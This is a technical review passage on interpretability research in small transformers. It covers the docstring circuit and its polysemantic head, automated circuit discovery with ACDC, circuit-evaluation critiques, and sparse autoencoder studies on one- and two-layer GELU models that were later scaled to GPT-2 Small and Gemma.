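Head 1.4 appears twice in the circuit and behaves differently each time. To find out why, Heimersheim and Janiak used short prompts with a special token, three different words, and the special token again. When the special token was `param`, the head attended from its second copy to the word after the first, as an induction head does. When it was a comma, the head attended from the second comma to itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the BOS token,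 which effectively does nothing. Earlier tokens also affected the behaviour. With an equals sign shortly before the second comma, the head switched to induction even at a comma. They thought this might help with default values such as `size=None`.

Janiak and colleagues followed this up later in 2023 in *Polysemantic Attention Head in a 4-Layer Transformer*. They classified about 5 million rows of head 1.4's attention pattern, one row per position, using 5,000 prompts from the training data. A row got a label only if a single simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. Attending to the previous few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity, and many rows fitted no label. About 87% of the rows at line breaks followed by three or seven spaces had no label. In many of these, the head seemed to attend from one line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation, a behaviour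 the docstring study had not found.

They then tested three behaviours on prompts built to elicit them, forcing the head to attend only to the BOS token at the position where the behaviour occurs:

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before → after | Mean probability of correct token, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
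| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions had little effect. The model therefore depends on all three behaviours, at least on prompts chosen to show them. A label such as "induction head" can be badly incomplete if it is based on one narrow task. The researchers suspected that sharing a head between functions saves parameters, but they made little progress on understanding how the head switches between them.

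Polysemantic heads like this also occur outside toy models. In 2026, work on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described one that had first appeared to measure line width by counting characters. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) raises the broader problem that one head may take part in several computations, and one computation may be spread over several heads. In either case, a list of heads would be a poor description of a circuit.

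### Automating the search

Patching by hand takes a long time. Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called ACDC and used the docstring circuit as one of their test cases. ACDC treats the model as a graph in which edges connect the token embeddings, the query, key and value inputs of each head, and the output. Attn-only-4l has 1,377 such edges. The algorithm works from the output back to the input:

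1. Choose an edge and replace the signal along it with its value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's, using KL divergence (zero when two distributions are identical).
3. If the divergence rose by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move on to the next edge.

Conmy and colleagues compared the results with the 37 edges that Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that it ranks an edge from the reference circuit above an edge outside it. ACDC scored 0.982. Subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, scored 0.937, and a ranking of components by gradient-based importance scored 0.805. ACDC scored lower on two tasks in GPT-2 Small, at 0.869 and 0.853. The results also depended on the replacement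 values. With zeros instead of corrupted activations, ACDC's score on the docstring task fell to 0.906 and subnetwork probing's fell to 0.428, which is worse than chance.

These scores measure agreement with a circuit that people drew, and that circuit performs the task badly:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
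| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC run on logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 37 edges proposed by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The smallest ACDC circuit closely resembles the hand-drawn one and fails in the same way. It contains heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, plus head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added only to improve performance. Both methods find the same main route, but the model needs many more connections to get the answer right. The 98-edge circuit keeps 7% of the connections and beats the eight heads on every measure. ACDC couldn't separate the two roles of head 1.4 because Conmy and colleagues had merged all token positions to save computation.

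Testing edges one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge, with two forward passes and one backward pass in total. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that on the docstring task these estimates correlate only modestly with the results of real patching (R² ≈ 0.27), yet the method recovers known circuits better than ACDC. The estimates can be imprecise because they only have to rank the edges in roughly the right order.

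### The docstring circuit as a hard case

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used the docstring task to test whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. Attn-only-4l chose the wrong name on 3,536 of their 10,000 test prompts. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the eight-head circuit matched the full model's average margin almost perfectly (1.017, where 1 is a perfect match). It gave the model's answer on 77.1% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 35.8% of those the model got wrong. When they used values from corrupted prompts instead, agreement on the correct answers fell to 47.2%, so the circuit's apparent quality depends heavily on which values replace the other heads' outputs.

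A model's wrong answers tend to have small margins, so a slight disturbance could flip them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, and the gap in how often circuits reproduced them remained in most of the docstring tests. However, a 500-edge circuit found with a refined form of edge attribution patching reproduced a larger share of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

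Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used a 24-edge version of the docstring circuit that matched the model's answers on 34% of new prompts, compared with 99% for a published circuit for a task in GPT-2 Small. Automated methods limited to 24 edges averaged between 28% and 37% on the docstring task, so the low match rate is probably due more to the circuit's size than to a poor choice of edges by hand.

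Geng and colleagues' main finding is that faithfulness, the usual score for how closely a circuit's output matches the model's, can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. Among altered versions of the docstring circuit, this happened in 5.6% of pairs when everything outside the circuit was replaced with values from other prompts, and in 18.6% when it was replaced with zeros. The average loss in agreement was small, at about 1.5 and 5.5 percentage points. They attribute the misrankings to the fact that these replacements also change the inputs to the heads inside the circuit, so a circuit can score well by working well on artificial inputs. In 100 selected cases from all their tasks, restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96. This is good evidence for the explanation in those cases, and the explanation also applies to the original docstring test, which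 replaced most of the model too.

### Models trained on a single task

Training a model only on the task being studied is another way to get a circuit that people can follow. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, did this with a task that researchers had already studied in GPT-2 Small, where the published circuit has 26 heads. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".

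Adhikari reduced the task to symbols. For a sequence such as BOS, John, Mary, John, MID, the correct answer is Mary, and MID marks where the model must give it. Six names and two possible orders make 60 sequences. The models have a residual stream of width 8 and no MLP layers or LayerNorm.

With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names about 50%. With two heads it was always right, and splitting the residual stream at the last position among its components, as in direct logit attribution, shows how. One head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors and the other's mostly along their difference:

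(correct + wrong) + (correct − wrong) = 2 · correct

The wrong name cancels out. Adhikari noted that the heads' roles are not completely separate, because the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

This account is much more complete than any of the docstring circuit, but it covers much less. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model would handle a new one. The names also appear in fixed positions, and without position embeddings accuracy fell to about 70%. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and the interpretation of even this small model was revised. In 2025 Adhikari described its layers as interacting through queries and values, but the published version, Adhikari (2026), describes them as interacting mainly through queries and keys.

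Adhikari suggested that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than their tasks require, because the same components serve many tasks. Head 1.4 fits this idea well. But comparing 2 heads with GPT-2 Small's 26 can't establish it, because GPT-2 Small also has to handle real sentences, where names appear in varying places and many other words could come next.

A single-task model can show that an architecture is capable of a computation, but not that training on ordinary text leads to the same solution. Its small size lets researchers check nearly every part. Attn-only-4l shows what training on ordinary text produced in one case, including shared heads, duplicate methods and heads that interfere, though it doesn't establish which of these the task requires. A single-task model could also help test whether attn-only-3l fails because it has too few layers. If a three-layer attention-only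 model trained only on docstring prompts learned to look up the next argument, the failure would have to come from attn-only-3l's training or limited capacity.

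## Neurons and sparse features in the GELU and SoLU models

The docstring study could follow information from head to head because attn-only-4l has no MLP layers. In the gelu and solu models, neurons account for about two-thirds of each layer's parameters, and researchers understand neurons less well than they do attention heads. In 2022, Nanda wrote that nobody had published an example of a fully understood transformer neuron, and suggested looking for one in a model with one or two layers.

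The easiest way to start studying a neuron is to look at the texts that activate it most. Nanda built Neuroscope, a website that covers 25 models, including small SoLU and GELU ones, and has a page for each neuron showing the 20 texts of 1,024 tokens that activated it most. One neuron in a one-layer SoLU model, for example, activates on " the" after " love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), a paper on a tool that adds search to Neuroscope's data, Nanda ran the models trained on web text and code over 1.4 billion tokens of C4 and 0.3 billion tokens of Python.

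In a one-layer model, a researcher can check such an observation against the weights. A neuron in gelu-1l adds

GELU(w_in · x + b) · w_out

to the residual stream, where x is the vector that the MLP layer reads. This output goes straight to the logits. Multiplying w_out by the unembedding matrix gives one number for each of the 48,262 tokens, and apart from the division in the final LayerNorm, these numbers show which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. If a neuron's top texts all contain base64 (binary data written as letters and digits), tokens common in base64 should have high values. With more layers, later heads and neurons can also read the neuron's output, and the list is no longer the whole story. Solu-1l has only one layer too, but it is harder to analyse exactly because each neuron's activation depends on the inputs to all the others.

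### Why top examples can mislead

Twenty texts are a tiny sample from 1.7 billion tokens, and they all come from one end of the neuron's activation range. Nanda described a neuron in BERT, an older language model from Google, whose top examples had a different theme in each dataset. In a set of trivia questions they were about song lyrics, in Wikipedia about historical events, and in books about taking objects out of containers. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

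In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in a one-layer Anthropic model, where one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They warned that many such neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged by their top examples, and that their other meanings appear only at lower activations. One of them rated both neurons and features from the method described below, using examples from the whole activation range and without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues thought Anthropic's earlier evaluations had relied too much on top examples, so the same concern applies to the higher share of readable neurons in SoLU models.

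They had also tried to prevent mixed neurons by design, as SoLU was meant to do. They had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. To see why, suppose four equally common contexts, A to D, each determine a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain in that case and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. The average loss is ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
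- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture wouldn't produce language models whose neurons each have one meaning, so they instead separated the activations of an ordinary trained model into simpler parts.

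### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their method was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For the MLP layer of gelu-1l, x contains the activations of all 2,048 neurons. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder uses those values to rebuild x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ

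ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector eᵢ detects feature i, dᵢ is the direction the feature contributes, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any token. Each dᵢ has length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ smaller and every dᵢ longer. If λ is too low, many features are active at once and are hard to interpret. If λ is too high, features stop activating, which is how Nanda's first few attempts failed.

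The dictionary has more features than the layer has neurons, so it can in principle recover features that the model stores in superposition. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script. This script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was highly active. They also searched for neurons with Arabic among their top 20 examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example, so an analysis based on neurons would have missed the feature.

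### Nanda's replication on gelu-1l

Anthropic didn't release its model, but gelu-1l was public and had a similar design. Nanda repeated the experiment on it within months and described the results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). Training the SAE took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

| | Anthropic's main SAE | Nanda's SAE for gelu-1l |
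|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the MLP layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Training data for the SAE | 8 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| Loss recovered | 79% | 92% |
| Features that never activate | 4% | none found |
| Very rarely active features | 7% (below 1 in 1,000,000 tokens) | about 60% (below 1 in 10,000 tokens) |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model works when x̂ replaces the real activations. It is 100% if predictions are as good as before and 0% if they are as bad as with the MLP layer's activations set to zero. Setting them to zero is a weak baseline, since replacing every activation with its average already recovers 25% in gelu-1l. The difference between 79% and 92% doesn't show that Nanda's SAE was better, because the two models differ and a weaker sparsity penalty raises the score.

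Nanda looked at the first eight features outside the very rare group, and six seemed interpretable. Features in the sample included:

- one for headlines and other text in title case, which came mostly from a single neuron
- one for a connective followed by a pronoun, as in "and I", which raises the logit of "'ll"
- one for the token " though"
- one for the token after "de", "se" or "le".

The sample is small and informal, and a bug let the decoder vectors drift from length one, which Nanda warned could have affected other results. Still, the method worked outside the lab that had developed it.

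Nanda was surprised by how many neurons each feature used. For about 92% of the ordinary features, the ten largest decoder weights accounted for less than 35% of the total squared weight. Only about 4% came mainly from one neuron. A single GELU neuron is fairly easy to understand because it adds up evidence and activates past a threshold, but Nanda had no comparable account of a feature spread over hundreds of neurons. He couldn't rule out that the real features are more concentrated and the SAE added noise.

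The SAE also used capacity on activity that has no effect on gelu-1l's output. The MLP layer's output matrix turns 2,048 numbers into 512, so three-quarters of the dimensions in x can't affect anything later in the model. Nanda recommended training future SAEs on the layer's output, which would also make them four times smaller.

### The very rare features

About 60% of the dictionary's features activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda couldn't interpret them, and removing them only lowered the loss recovered from 92% to 91%. Their encoder vectors were almost identical, and 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average (1 means the same direction). Their decoder vectors pointed in many directions. A second SAE with a different random seed learned nearly the same encoder direction, so Nanda suspected the direction reflected something real about gelu-1l. But when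 Nanda prevented an SAE from using that direction, a new group of rare features formed around another direction.

A reader suggested that the features were dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a useless feature to activate as rarely as possible, and one direction may do this best for a given set of activations. All the dying features would then converge on that direction, whatever the random seed, or on the next best one if it was unavailable. Because a feature's weights change only when it activates, the last step from activating very rarely to never activating could take a very long time. Nanda found this explanation persuasive. It accounts for most of the odd results without assuming a hidden concept in the model, but the reader didn't test its prediction that such features keep getting rarer during training.

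Templeton, Batson and Henighan cited Nanda's finding in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread and described these features as a barrier to building larger SAEs, since they took up most of the capacity of very wide ones. Researchers continued to use gelu-1l as a low-compute first test for improvements. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used a one-layer GELU model by Nanda alongside Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Their design separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating its strength, so that the sparsity penalty doesn't make active features look weaker than they are.

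### Attention features in gelu-2l

In *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the second attention layer of gelu-2l. They took each head's weighted sum of value vectors, which has 64 numbers, and concatenated the sums from all eight heads into a 512-number input. Because each head had its own block of the input, they could see how much each head contributes to a feature.

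The SAE had 16,384 features, with about 12 active on an average token, and recovered 87% of the loss. About 24% of the features never activated. The researchers examined the first 50 features and judged 82% of the live ones interpretable. Some activated in particular contexts, such as a question that starts with "Which" or a text about pets. Others were induction features, each tied to one predicted token.

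They studied one of these in detail. It activates when a token that "board" followed earlier appears again, as at the end of "blackboard: shared black". Several tests agreed on how it works:

- Head 1.6, which also behaves as an induction head on repeated random tokens, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation.
- When the feature was active, that head mostly attended to earlier "board" tokens.
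- Activation patching showed that the feature needs head 0.2, a previous-token head.
- When the researchers removed the feature, 82% of the resulting increase in loss fell on tokens where "board" was the right answer.

This two-head circuit was already known from attention-only models. Here it appears in a model with MLP layers and is described for one word. The match was less clean at low activations, where the feature also responded to other things.

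To find more induction features, the researchers selected 586 candidates with at least 60% of their decoder weight, measured by vector length, in head 1.6's block. For each candidate, they found the token whose logit the feature raised most and tested the feature on 200 texts containing that token. An induction feature should stay inactive the first time a pair such as "black" and "board" appears, and activate on "black" when the pair appears again. 450 candidates did this more than 60% of the time, compared with 3 of 500 features that depended little on head 1.6. The count probably misses some induction features, because head 1.4 also does some induction.

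If the model has an induction feature for every token, an SAE would need around 50,000 features just for this family, three times as many as this SAE had. Larger models could require a great deal of compute for this.

Head 1.6 does more than induction. Replacing its output with an average switched off 443 of the 450 induction features, but it also worsened the model's predictions on tokens where features that predict punctuation, underscores and variable names in code were active. On tokens where the variable-name feature was active, the loss rose from 0.26 to 0.77, while replacing another head's output with an average barely changed it. Head 1.4 in the docstring circuit also has several functions. For head 1.6, the SAE helped the researchers find functions they hadn't been looking for.

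### From gelu-2l to GPT-2 Small and Gemma

The same group then trained an SAE for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 attention layers, with few changes to the method. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), they repeated the induction test on layer 6, which has one known induction head. They loosened the threshold for candidates slightly, to 50% of the decoder weight. Of 158 candidates, 117 (74%) passed, close to the 77% in gelu-2l, and none of the control features did.

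Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, added Gemma-2B, a model from Google with about two billion parameters:

| Model | Attention layers studied | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Live features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gelu-2l | second of 2 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | all 12 | 3–21 | 76–99% | 80% on average |
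| Gemma-2B | one | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The results for Gemma look worse on every measure, but each percentage in the last column comes from only 30 features per layer. The difference between 83% and 66% is about five features, which could be due to chance. The larger number of active features is harder to dismiss because it makes each token's explanation longer.

These results show that a method developed on a toy language model worked on larger ones, but not that the features of gelu-2l recur there. Nobody matched the "board" feature, or any other, to a counterpart in GPT-2 Small. The group found induction and context features in all three models, but it was looking for them and acknowledged that familiar families were probably overrepresented. GPT-2 Small also had features the group hadn't come across in gelu-2l, including some that continue a sequence such as "15, 16" and some that suppress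 a word used earlier. The group hadn't searched all of gelu-2l's features, so gelu-2l may have these too.

The method did produce new findings about GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of its 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. They also found that, among induction heads that had seemed redundant, some specialise in long repeated passages and others in short ones.

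### Would a random network look just as interpretable?

All of these studies count a feature as interpretable if its examples show a pattern that a person can describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether such patterns depend on anything the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from examples and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature.

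The scores for trained and random models were often similar, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the curves overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. A random network still turns the same token into the same vector, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "trainers" in an untrained network. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The random models didn't show this increase, but the usual scores didn't reflect this difference.

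Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar check on their one-layer model by shuffling its weights. The shuffled model gave many single-token features and others they couldn't make sense of, and its automated scores were clearly lower. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest model than in their largest, so the problem may be less serious at the size of gelu-1l. They argued that high average scores aren't enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

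The gelu-1l and gelu-2l studies relied on human judgement rather than automated scores, but neither reported a comparison with random weights. Some of their evidence is therefore weaker than it looks. Nanda's feature for " though" is of a type that a random network can produce, and the 82% figure for gelu-2l doesn't distinguish such features from more complex ones. The "board" feature is much stronger evidence because it depends on two heads working together, and removing it harms the predictions it should harm, which can't happen in a network that predicts nothing well.

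Researchers could also compare gelu-2l with a two-layer model on Hugging Face that has the same dimensions and tokenizer. Its maker configured training for only 200 million tokens, on a dataset whose name suggests text generated from the word-pair statistics of C4 and code. In such text, only the current token helps predict the next one. Features found in both models would probably reflect word pairs, while features found only in gelu-2l would be better candidates for learned use of context.

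### What has changed since 2022

Neuroscope's approach fits current models less well. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) notes that the site hasn't kept up with newer models, many of which use gated neurons. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, each of which can be positive or negative, so there are four cases to examine. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron whose output promotes the word "again". The clearest examples, such as the token "once" before "again", came when both numbers were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. The activations in this case are small, so a list of the neuron's largest activations would have left these examples out. Neurons in the gelu models have only one input value each, so practice on them doesn't prepare a student to examine all four cases.

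Some researchers have also moved from studying activations to studying weights. SAEs describe what a layer represents, but not how its parameters compute it. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) addressed this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with VPD, the weight-splitting technique described earlier, which is closer than SAEs to the original aim of reverse engineering. Some of the pieces they found span several attention heads, and they used such pieces to edit how a small model predicts emoticons.

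Nanda has become less optimistic about that aim. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research after SAEs did worse than linear probes, a much simpler method, at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. In December 2025, the team described a broader shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured on concrete tasks. When arguing for toy models in 2022, Nanda had treated learning how to reverse engineer a transformer as worth pursuing for its own sake. By the newer standard, a result on gelu-1l matters mainly if it leads to a method that outperforms simpler ones on a large model.
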